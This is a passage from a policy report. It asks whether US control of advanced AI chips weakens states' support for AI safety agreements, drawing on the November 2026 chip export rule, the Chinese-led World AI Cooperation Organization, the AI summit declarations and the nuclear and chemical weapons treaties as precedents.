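| Malaysia | Tells data centers to comply; prepares an advisory | Asks the US to clarify licensing | Mild: asks for evidence of re-exports | None reported |
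| Thailand | Finance Ministry welcomes the tidying-up | Seeks talks on criteria and exemptions | None reported | None reported |
| Indonesia | Urges checks on customers and their workloads | Plans talks on licensing | None reported | None reported |
| Brazil | None reported | None reported | In the press, not officially | One Chinese supercomputer planned, before the rule |

Most of the entries are in the first two columns. The last column is nearly empty, as one would expect if no other supplier could fill the gap, and Huawei makes only a small fraction of the compute Nvidia does. Brazil's entry is a partial exception. In August 2026 its government planned to spend 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). The plan came three months before the rule, so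 it can't be a response to it, but it means Brazil had already begun to hedge.

None of the five governments, in their reported statements, linked the rule to cooperation on AI safety. No minister threatened to leave a safety body or asked for licences in return for safety commitments. That includes Singapore, which has some cooperation it could withhold because its own safety institute tests AI models. Brazil and Indonesia signed up in Shanghai to a Chinese-led AI organization, but neither presented that as a response to the chip rule. The American side did not make the link either. BIS justified the rule on national security grounds, and Helberg's criterion for a trusted partner concerned keeping technology secure. Brazil has said so little officially that its silence on the link is weak evidence of its position.

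### From a trade rule to a treaty

Within days, several governments promised to help enforce a rule they had no part in making. Malaysia warned its data centers about blacklisted firms, and Indonesia told operators to check their customers' workloads, though the rule's legal duties fall on companies, not governments. In the earlier ranking of buy-in, helping to enforce a rule was usually the most demanding step. The legitimacy objection would predict more reluctance, since BIS consulted none of these governments publicly and favored US companies.

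It also bears on Belfield's proposal that only states with certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips, which relies on the same pressure as the November rule. Early evidence suggests that states hosting a lot of American hardware would comply, at least at first, because they need the next shipment. In the inequality, the penalty *p* is large and immediate for them. The checks are also useful for safety, because an inspector looking for an illegal training run would want to know who is renting the chips and what they are computing. Hafid asked Indonesian operators to find out roughly the same things.

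But promising to watch for smugglers is a much smaller commitment than ratifying a treaty. A ministry can issue an advisory quickly and later ignore it, whereas a treaty may need a parliamentary vote and would bind the next government too. Customer checks also leave the information with the operator or the host government. Foreign inspectors inside a data center in Johor or Jakarta would be much more intrusive, and nobody has asked these governments whether they would accept them. Malaysia's monitoring law, if it passes, would show that the country is willing to develop the means to inspect data centers, though not necessarily to let outsiders use them.

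The politeness may not be good evidence of acceptance either. A government that is asking for licences has good reason to keep its complaints private, so public statements in November probably understate the resentment. None of the five was negotiating a binding safety agreement at the time, so there were no obvious talks to quit in protest. BIS also chose countries with many American chips or plans for them, and these have much more to lose from a quarrel with the supplier than a country with few data centers would.

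The reactions could easily change once BIS starts deciding applications, because so far the governments have been responding to the possibility of refusals. If Nvidia resumes shipments and the licences come quickly, they will have lost little by cooperating. If local companies wait months while American competitors fill their nearby data centers with chips, Malaysia and Thailand may find it harder to say the rule helps their own industries.

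## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the competing AI declarations

An excluded state that dislikes rules written in Washington can join another body instead of openly refusing them. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries in the November chip rule, had signed the founding treaty of a Chinese-led AI organization four months earlier. If that organization drew states away from safety agreements, the compute hierarchy could weaken those agreements without any state refusing to sign them. There is little sign of this so far. The treaty places almost no safety obligations on its members, and the clearest refusals of AI declarations have come from the United States, which has the most compute.

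### The treaty signed in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The organization is headquartered in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

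The treaty has four aims, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through its articles:

- to develop AI that serves people and is available to all
- to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it
- to narrow the divide between countries that have AI technology and those that don't
- to deal with AI's risks together and promote safe and trustworthy systems

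The organization is also supposed to match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, and to coordinate members' rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 29 original signatories ratified, 20 could hold a meeting and 14 of those could carry a decision. China would have one vote, like every other member, whereas the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council.

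None of the provisions Magliveras describes requires members to follow any safety rule, such as testing models, reporting accidents, admitting inspectors or limiting training runs. The firmest duties are to pay annual dues and to give at least a year's notice before leaving. But Magliveras thinks the organization could later adopt binding principles without negotiating another treaty.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, in a decision printed by 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms that China was the first to ratify. Three days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Nearly four months after the signing ceremony,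 only China, the organization's host, had ratified, though that may just reflect slow parliaments. If only three states ratified, two of them could make decisions for the whole organization.

### Who signed, and what China offers them

The 29 countries include ten from Africa, five from Southeast Asia, four from Central Asia, and Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also names Pakistan, whose foreign minister signed. Eight more countries followed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

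Few of the original signatories have much AI capacity of their own. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, checked them against an index of AI capacity by Tortoise Media, a British news company. Apart from China, only Malaysia, Brazil and Russia were in the top 30, and none of the three ranked above 24th.

China has promised 5,000 training opportunities over five years, centers for applying AI in several developing regions, and wider access to Mazu, its AI system for early weather warnings. If China reserved the training for the other 37 members, each would get about 27 places a year. Starr doesn't mention advanced chips when describing the package. China is short of them, so it would struggle to offer many. It can more easily offer its open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. These models help countries use AI, but a country that wants to train a leading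 model would still need the chips.

Outside experts disagree about how much WAICO matters. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments from a Slovak research institute, Veronika Blablová says WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Michael Caster, of the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19, worries more about its influence on norms, because a body that trains officials and sets standards can gradually change what governments regard as normal.

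If Blablová is right about the voting bloc, it could help or hinder a safety agreement. WAICO's members might follow China into a treaty it had helped write, so negotiators would have much less persuading to do. But if the US had drafted the treaty alone and China left it, they might leave too.

Some members want technology at least as much as influence. Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, described WAICO as part of "equitable technology transfer," and Russia's deputy prime minister hopes to promote Russian AI abroad through it. Resentment of US chip controls may also have motivated some members. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO's open approach with an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. But a Chinese institute's description of the organization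 is weak evidence of why Lesotho or Oman signed.

### A voice or chips?

Drafters of a safety agreement need to know whether excluded states want a voice or compute. Offering a state a seat or a vote gives it a voice, and requires the leading powers to give up some control but no hardware. If a state wants compute, someone has to supply chips or the money to rent them. In the inequality from the first section, a voice mainly lowers *f*, the political cost of endorsing an unfair rule, while compute raises *s*, the value of membership.

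The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

This ranking is some of the best evidence that governments see safety as a lower priority than catching up. But it doesn't break governments down by income, so it's unclear how much poor states influenced the result. Capacity-building is also a vague term that can cover trained officials, reliable electricity or a national supercomputer. And a government that ranks safety second may still accept safety rules.

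Guterres asked in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries. In New Delhi in February, he had proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. A year before that, at the Paris summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governing AI includes ensuring access to it, and listed computing power first among the things the Global South lacks. Both men asked for affordable access to compute, but neither asked for an end to US export controls.

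Other governments and groups have put more weight on having a say in AI governance. *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*, from the country's telecommunications regulator, ART, presents the signing as a chance to shape global AI governance. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* reports a similar argument from an African technology organization, which wants African countries to help write AI standards instead of relying only on those developed elsewhere. According to Tanner and colleagues, several participants in a later expert discussion thought Geneva had been the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance.

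WAICO gives its members a vote and some training but, so far, no promise of advanced chips. Dozens of governments signed anyway, which suggests that having a say has some value to them even without chips. But they gave up very little by joining, so they might not accept inspections in return for the same benefits.

### Who signed what

There have been four main declarations on AI since 2023. The first, the Bletchley Declaration, was about severe risks. The Paris summit declaration of February 2025 was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 was about spreading AI's benefits. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, was again about the risks.

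The table shows which of ten states signed the first two of these texts, based on the host governments' published lists of signatories. It also shows which signed up to WAICO and to Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Starr lists the members of both.

| | Access to advanced chips | Bletchley 2023 | Paris 2025 | WAICO | Pax Silica |
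|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the world's supply | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Close ally, buys freely | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Close ally, buys freely | Yes | Yes | No | Through the EU |
| China | Strictest US controls, some chips of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE | Large buyer, under US licences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Buys from US companies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
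| Singapore | US licences since November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Invited, undecided in September | Yes |
| Brazil | US licences since November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | US licences since November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Few chips, mainly because of cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The states that refused to sign AI declarations are in the top two rows, not near the bottom, where they should be if a lack of chips made states refuse. All seven states from China downward signed both texts, including those under US controls and the one that mostly can't afford chips. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined WAICO after signing both, so they added it to the other declarations rather than replacing them.

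The ten are not a random sample, because Britain had invited all of them to Bletchley. Only four of WAICO's original 29 signatories signed that declaration, and about nine signed in Paris. The other twenty or so signed neither. Some, such as Belarus, were probably never welcome at these summits, and others may have stayed away for lack of interest or staff. The record therefore supports the narrower claim that excluded states usually sign when invited, but it offers much less evidence about the many that were not invited.

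The last two columns look more like a split over chips. Four of the ten states signed up to WAICO, five belong to Pax Silica, and none is in both. But the timing doesn't fit the idea that countries turn to China after the US denies them chips. Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO in July, when their companies could still buy American chips without a licence. The UAE did need licences but joined Pax Silica, probably because it depends on American chips.

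Governments do not have to choose between the two groups, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. Indonesia's coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, called them "not necessarily at odds." Singapore's digital ministry took a similar view, telling parliament that it would weigh the WAICO invitation alongside its other engagements and saw little point in comparing initiatives one by one (MDDI, 2026).

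### What the United States has refused

The US has publicly explained its opposition several times. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," and the US did not sign the summit's declaration. That September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" and arguing that bureaucracies and central control would hold back AI adoption.

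The United States has voted in line with its speeches. When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US sent an adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, and the adviser stressed economic growth and AI adoption.

This supports McBride and Thierer's suggestion, mentioned earlier, that states with advanced chips may be more likely to refuse. It also resembles the entry game, in which a leader who expects to win the race has little to gain from an agreement. But compute can't be the whole explanation. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when the US was already far ahead, so the change of president probably explains more than the American lead does. Britain, which has far less compute, also refused to sign in Paris, for almost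 the opposite reason to Vance's. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security.

China has the second-largest share of compute and has supported nearly every global forum. The game would predict this too, since rules that restrain the leader help whoever is in second place. But neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call in November 2026. Only six countries did, including France and Canada, according to The Next Web (2026). Most poorer states also did not sign, and it isn't clear how many of them France asked.

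### What a signature is worth

The declarations bind nobody, so one could argue that none of this matters much. The Paris Call promises outside testing of AI models only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The New Delhi declaration shows how little a signature can mean. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the summit. The United States evidently saw no contradiction, because the text was voluntary and mostly about access and growth.

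The objection is right about signatures, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. The same is true of China's talks with the US. Kenya's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is therefore very weak evidence that Kenya would admit inspectors.

A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. If signing has no downside, a government that still refuses must object to the idea itself or want to make a public point. Excluded states could easily have protested over chips by staying off these lists, but the seven in the table did not. This is modest evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that resentment of the hierarchy makes states reject AI safety on principle. It doesn't test the more plausible version, that states will agree to general statements but resist a treaty that would limit what they may build.

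WAICO is binding, but it's no better as a test. Its members must pay dues and follow procedures, but they don't have to give up anything in AI development. A proper test would need an agreement that requires such concessions and is open to every state.

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (2026). Independent oversight would demand more of governments than any of the four declarations did. Judging by their statements so far, many developing countries would probably ask for compute and a share in the decisions before agreeing to it. The US objection is harder to negotiate over, because Washington rejects a global framework on any terms.

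## Which states without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and which refused

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) comes closer than any of the AI declarations to a proper test of whether hierarchy undermines buy-in. Every state may join it, and members without nuclear weapons must give up the option of building them. Nearly every country accepted those terms, including several that could have built a bomb within a few years. Most of the states that kept refusing had a dangerous rival. Some states stayed out for decades because they resented the treaty's unfairness, but since then that resentment has mostly limited what else members will accept.

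### The unequal terms

The treaty puts its members into two classes. The five states that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help anyone else acquire them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Mattelaer 2026). All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that their civilian plants aren't feeding a weapons program. In exchange, they are supposed to get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed" (Arms Control Association, *The NPT at 50*). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) notes that critics make a similar complaint about AI proposals that rely on a club of advanced states.

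### Who joined, and when

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It had about 140 members by 1990 and 187 by 2000. France and China, which could have joined with their weapons from the start, waited until 1992. The treaty now has 190 members, or 191 counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Other members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid. Ford describes how officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk to avoid either displaying it or throwing it away.

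India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026). All but South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011, have nuclear weapons.

Verdier (*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, 2008) sorts states by what it took to get them to join. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were among those that ratified quickly. They were at peace with their neighbors, and membership gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. Most NATO and Soviet bloc countries also joined readily, because a superpower's weapons already protected them. Brazil, Argentina, Chile, South Africa and its neighbors, Cuba and Algeria held out for decades.

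### What it took to bring a state in

Verdier models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. A state joins if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *k*

- *a* is the payment for joining, such as reactor fuel or a promise of military protection.
- *d* is the penalty for staying out.
- *z* is what the state would gain over its rival if it alone had the bomb.
- *k* is the cost of building one (Verdier writes *c*).

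The left side corresponds to *s* and *p* in the earlier inequality, and the right side is the value of the option a state gives up. Unlike that inequality, this one has no term for unfairness.

Suppose the treaty offers benefits worth 2 and the penalty for staying out is 3, for a total incentive of 5. A state with *z* = 8 and *k* = 4 needs at least 4, so it joins. If its rivalry is sharper and *z* = 10, it needs 6, and a superpower has to add something worth at least 1. At *z* = 20 it needs 16, and the nuclear powers may lose less by punishing the state for staying out than by offering enough to make it join. They don't raise the benefits for everyone, because states that would have joined anyway would also receive the increase.

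Verdier tested the model on data up to 2002 from 157 countries, 151 of which ratified the treaty. The test used Cox regression, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which states that haven't yet ratified do so.

| Factor | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Superpower's defense guarantee, outside the Rio Pact | +71% |
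| Membership of the Rio Pact, the US defense treaty with Latin America | −57% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| US aid per person one standard deviation above average | +4% |

151 ratifications in 1,246 country-years is about 12% a year. If that rate were constant, which Verdier's method doesn't assume, 72% of states would ratify within ten years. A rivalry would lower that to about 52%, and a guarantee would raise it to about 90%.

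Rich and populous states took longer to ratify. Verdier uses wealth and population as proxies for the ability to build a bomb, so this supports the prediction that threshold states are more reluctant. The number of existing members made no noticeable difference, which counts against the idea that governments joined because everyone else had. Verdier has no ready explanation for why Latin American states were slow to ratify, beyond their love-hate relationship with Washington. The region's own ban on nuclear weapons, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, may also have mattered.

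Way and Sasikumar studied the same question in 2004. According to O'Mahoney's *The smiling Buddha effect* (2020), they considered a wide range of motives, including how a defense pact might offset a threatening neighborhood and how industrial development combines with high energy needs.

### Fuel as leverage

O'Mahoney's research in government archives shows how much the pressure on holdouts varied over time. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered officials not to push other countries to ratify. He and his adviser Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that they would rather it did not ratify, so that China would stay unsure of Japan's intentions.

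India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. Five days later, Kissinger ordered a review of American policy on the treaty. The United States then led Japan and Italy to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel depended on ratification. Canada, which had no nuclear weapons, explicitly made ratification a condition of supplying uranium to Italy and a reactor to South Korea. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. O'Mahoney considers the threats crucial, though not the only cause. Most earlier accounts credited the United States with South Korea's decision, but O'Mahoney credits Canada.

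Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) attributes the treaty's spread mainly to American effort. In her account, the United States starts with diplomacy, then offers inducements, and uses coercion last, and governments politically close to it need the least persuading. The events of 1974 to 1976 fit her account only partly, because close allies needed threats and some of those threats came from Canada.

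The pressure also depended on suppliers acting together. From the late 1970s, the United States, Canada and Australia, which dominated uranium sales, disagreed with France, Germany and other countries that were willing to build sensitive fuel plants for customers abroad. The exporters' group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier estimates that the rate of ratification in 1977–91 was half what it was before and after. The Cold War ended at about the time the suppliers reunited, so their split can't fully explain the slowdown. Still, the slowdown supports the earlier point that a supplier's leverage depends on having no rival.

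### India's refusal and its reward

India objected to the treaty as discriminatory from the start, because it accepted five countries' arsenals and prohibited everyone else's. *NPT@50* (Kumar, 2020), written for an Indian defense institute, still calls the treaty a flawed bargain that never opened a credible path to disarmament. India also had a security motive for refusing to join. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later.

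Scholars disagree about why India refused to join. Verdier cites work by Mutimer that attributes the refusal mainly to the way the nuclear powers present the spread of weapons, rather than their own arsenals, as the great threat to world stability. Verdier thinks instead that compliance was unusually burdensome for India, and that the nuclear powers would not agree to disarm in return, as India demanded.

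India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied. In 1975 the leading exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on which nuclear goods to control. From 1992 the group generally refused nuclear sales to any state, other than the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, that didn't open all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. India refused to open all of its facilities. The United States imposed sanctions on India after it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

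Seven years later, President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, and in September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its rule. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones and reaffirmed its moratorium on testing. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

The exemption is some evidence that India objected more to the treaty's practical burdens than to its discrimination. The treaty was as discriminatory in 2008 as in 1968, yet India accepted inspections once they restricted it little and brought it fuel. However, the deal also treated India as a nuclear-weapon state in all but name, so it removed much of the insult as well as the burdens.

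Other countries had given up the bomb partly for access to nuclear trade, and they now saw India, a holdout, get that access while keeping its weapons. Ahmed and Khan, in a Pakistani journal, argue that selective enforcement and exclusive arrangements are eroding the whole nonproliferation system. Their view is hardly neutral, since Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and didn't get one, but India's case fits their description. Members of an AI agreement that withheld chips from nonmembers would also be tempted to make an exception for a large market.

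### Why Brazil, Argentina and South Africa joined late

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. By then the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops had left neighboring Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. Zambia, Zimbabwe and Tanzania joined the same year, and Namibia and Angola followed. None of these five had a weapons program to protect. Verdier attributes the change in the region to South Africa's disarmament, in which he thinks American diplomacy played an important part.

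Brazil stayed outside the treaty until 1998, although its navy minister of 1979–84 saw no military need for a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes him as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Argentina stayed outside until 1995. Both countries objected to the treaty's separate rules for states with and without nuclear weapons, and both wanted to develop nuclear technology without foreign limits. Civilians replaced the military government in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two countries then began to open their nuclear plants to each other, and their old rivalry had largely faded by the time they joined.

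Verdier gives more weight to the suppliers, who tightened their export rules again in the early 1990s. He writes that the late joiners, except possibly some former Soviet republics, received no incentives beyond those in the treaty. That is hard to reconcile with the credit he gives American diplomacy in South Africa. For Brazil and Argentina, the domestic changes seem at least as important. South Africa, Brazil and Argentina did not win fairer terms by waiting, because the treaty's text had not changed since 1968.

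### Did threshold states refuse?

The earlier inequality led to a prediction that most refusals would come from threshold states and that most of the poorest states would sign.

| | Able to build a bomb? | Joined | Probable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | No serious plans | 1969 | Few threats; reactor fuel |
| Sweden | Yes | 1970 | Expected its neighbors to hold back too |
| South Korea | Had ambitions | 1975 | Canadian threat; American protection |
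| Japan | Yes | 1976 | Fuel supplies; American protection |
| South Africa | Had built six | 1991 | Fewer threats; change of government |
| Tanzania | No | 1991 | Change in South Africa |
| Brazil | Probably | 1998 | Civilian rule; end of rivalry with Argentina |
| India | Tested in 1974 | Never | Rivalry with China; objection to the two classes |

The prediction is about half right. The three nuclear-armed states that never joined were all threshold states, or nearly so, when the treaty opened, and most poor countries signed. But most threshold states also joined. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop its own weapons "rather quickly and quite easily," but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. Sweden joined early, without any special concession. The prediction also fails for Tanzania, a poor state with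 no prospect of a bomb, which stayed out for two decades.

Sweden's reasoning helps to explain the error. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, describes the treaty's core as an exchange among the states *without* the bomb, each of which gives it up because it expects the others to do the same. A threshold state's restraint therefore helps to keep its neighbors restrained, which makes its *r* in the inequality larger than the invented figure of 1. A state could not expect this benefit if it had a rival that already had the bomb or was sure to get it.

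A better prediction is that threshold states refuse when they have a dangerous rival and no protector. It is unclear what protection would mean for AI. A leading power could promise its partners lasting access to its best models, but they would have to trust it not to cut them off in a dispute.

### Whether membership restrains anyone

More than thirty states have started nuclear weapons programs, and ten acquired the bomb, according to work by Gibbons and Herzog that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) describes. That leaves some 160 countries that never started a program. They gave up little by joining the treaty, and their compliance since then is almost no evidence that it restrained them.

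If North Korea counts as having left the treaty, four of the five states outside it have nuclear weapons, while none of the 185 states that joined as non-nuclear members does. The treaty should not get credit for the whole difference, since those four may be outside it because they wanted the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating each state's general willingness to commit to treaties and accounting for it when comparing members with nonmembers. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method can't remove the problem entirely, since a government might like treaties in general and still want a bomb. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu also surveyed 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed or insignificant results.

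The benefits members receive could even work against the treaty's purpose. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical aid and found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The aid may not be the cause, since governments that already wanted a bomb may have asked for that kind of help. Hymans (2011), by contrast, argues that civil nuclear cooperation often hampers a developing country's ability to build weapons.

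*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that energy programs seldom lead to bombs, partly because governments that feared they would stepped in to prevent it. If that is right, nuclear energy aid was fairly safe because of these precautions. AI chips given to states as a reward for joining a safety agreement would need similar precautions, because the same chips can support a hospital's work or a prohibited training run.

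### What members accept after joining

Some states joined the treaty and then cheated. Verdier notes that Iraq employed seven thousand people in a secret weapons program and hid it from inspectors for nearly a decade. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* credits the protocol with making inspections more effective.

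The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Most treaty members have adopted it, but Brazil and Egypt, which had both accepted the basic inspections, have refused on grounds of fairness. In its 2008 defense strategy, Brazil ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused mainly because Israel remains outside the treaty.

Other members protested by writing their own treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some scholars and activists have gone further and proposed leaving or replacing the NPT, according to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*. No government has left over the NPT's inequality. North Korea, the only state to leave, blamed American hostility.

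Members also argue about disarmament at the review conferences, which normally take place every five years. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. SWP blames a dispute between the United States and Iran over a passage on Iran's nuclear program. Many states without nuclear weapons had been ready to accept a text that did little for disarmament, and when even that failed, they used their closing statements to stress the treaty's value. Earlier warnings of the treaty's collapse have proved premature. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* reported in 2012 that many people already saw the system as in distress.

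Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviewed the arguments about whether disarmament by the nuclear powers would win more cooperation from other states, and concluded that it might help at the margin but would not bring cooperation by itself. Brazil's position on the protocol suggests that disarmament could help with some states, if Brazil meant what it wrote. Verdier warns that it could also backfire, because many countries do without the bomb only while a nuclear power protects them, and they might reconsider if their protector disarmed.

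The debates of 2026 fit Verdier's concern better. SWP finds that politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are discussing whether their countries might need nuclear options of their own, and that public debate is growing in South Korea and Japan. None of these countries is known to have decided to build a bomb. They are worried about Russia or China and no longer sure that the United States would defend them. Other countries criticize the treaty's inequality more loudly.

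## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the exporters' club beside it

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and applies the same ban to every member, so the objection India and Argentina made to the nuclear treaty doesn't apply. But a few dozen mostly rich countries run their own export controls on chemicals and equipment. Developing countries have complained for more than thirty years that these controls break the treaty's promise of peaceful trade. Nearly all of these countries joined the treaty anyway, including the loudest critics. The convention is the closest precedent for an AI safety treaty whose sponsors keep their chip controls.

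### How the Australia Group works

In early 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries then restricted chemical exports, but their rules differed and buyers tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*.

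The Australia Group (2026) has 42 countries and the European Union as members. About three-quarters of the countries are European and none is African. China and Russia are not members. It is a supplier group with no charter, according to FAS, an American scientists' organization, and it decides by consensus. Each government issues its own licences.

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the five lists of goods that members agree to control: ingredients for chemical weapons, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for biological work, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The first list had 54 chemicals in the mid-1990s and now has more than 60, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*.

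Thiodiglycol is a typical case. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Suppose a German company wants to sell some to a factory abroad and applies to the German government for a licence. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* explains that the Group expects officials to refuse if they fear the factory will make weapons. They also tell the other members about the refusal. Under the Group's "no undercut" policy, Japan should then consult Germany before it lets a Japanese company make the same sale. Members can also stop unlisted goods if they suspect the buyer.

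### What the Convention asks and offers

Every member promises under Article I, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, never to develop, make, acquire or keep chemical weapons. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stockpiles and had to destroy them. Members also declare their relevant chemical plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague.

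In return, members expect open trade. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to carry out the treaty in a way that "avoids hampering the economic or technological development" of other members. It also forbids restrictions on chemical trade among members that are "incompatible with the obligations" of the treaty. The dispute is over whether that phrase covers every barrier to peaceful trade, in which case the Group's controls break the treaty, or whether it permits controls that keep ingredients away from weapons makers.

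The treaty limits trade with states outside it. It sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1993 editorial in a newsletter about the treaty, sets out the rules for Schedules 2 and 3, the two less dangerous ones. For the treaty's first three years, an outside state needed a certificate saying what it would use these chemicals for. From April 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with outside states, while Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, still needed only a certificate.

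### The promise of August 1992

India, Iran, Pakistan and Cuba were among the Australia Group's critics while diplomats were negotiating the treaty in Geneva. According to Brockmann, non-aligned states argued that Article XI would prohibit barriers to the chemical trade. They had a reasonable case, because a country that has given up chemical weapons and opened its plants to inspectors has offered better evidence of its intentions than a licence application does.

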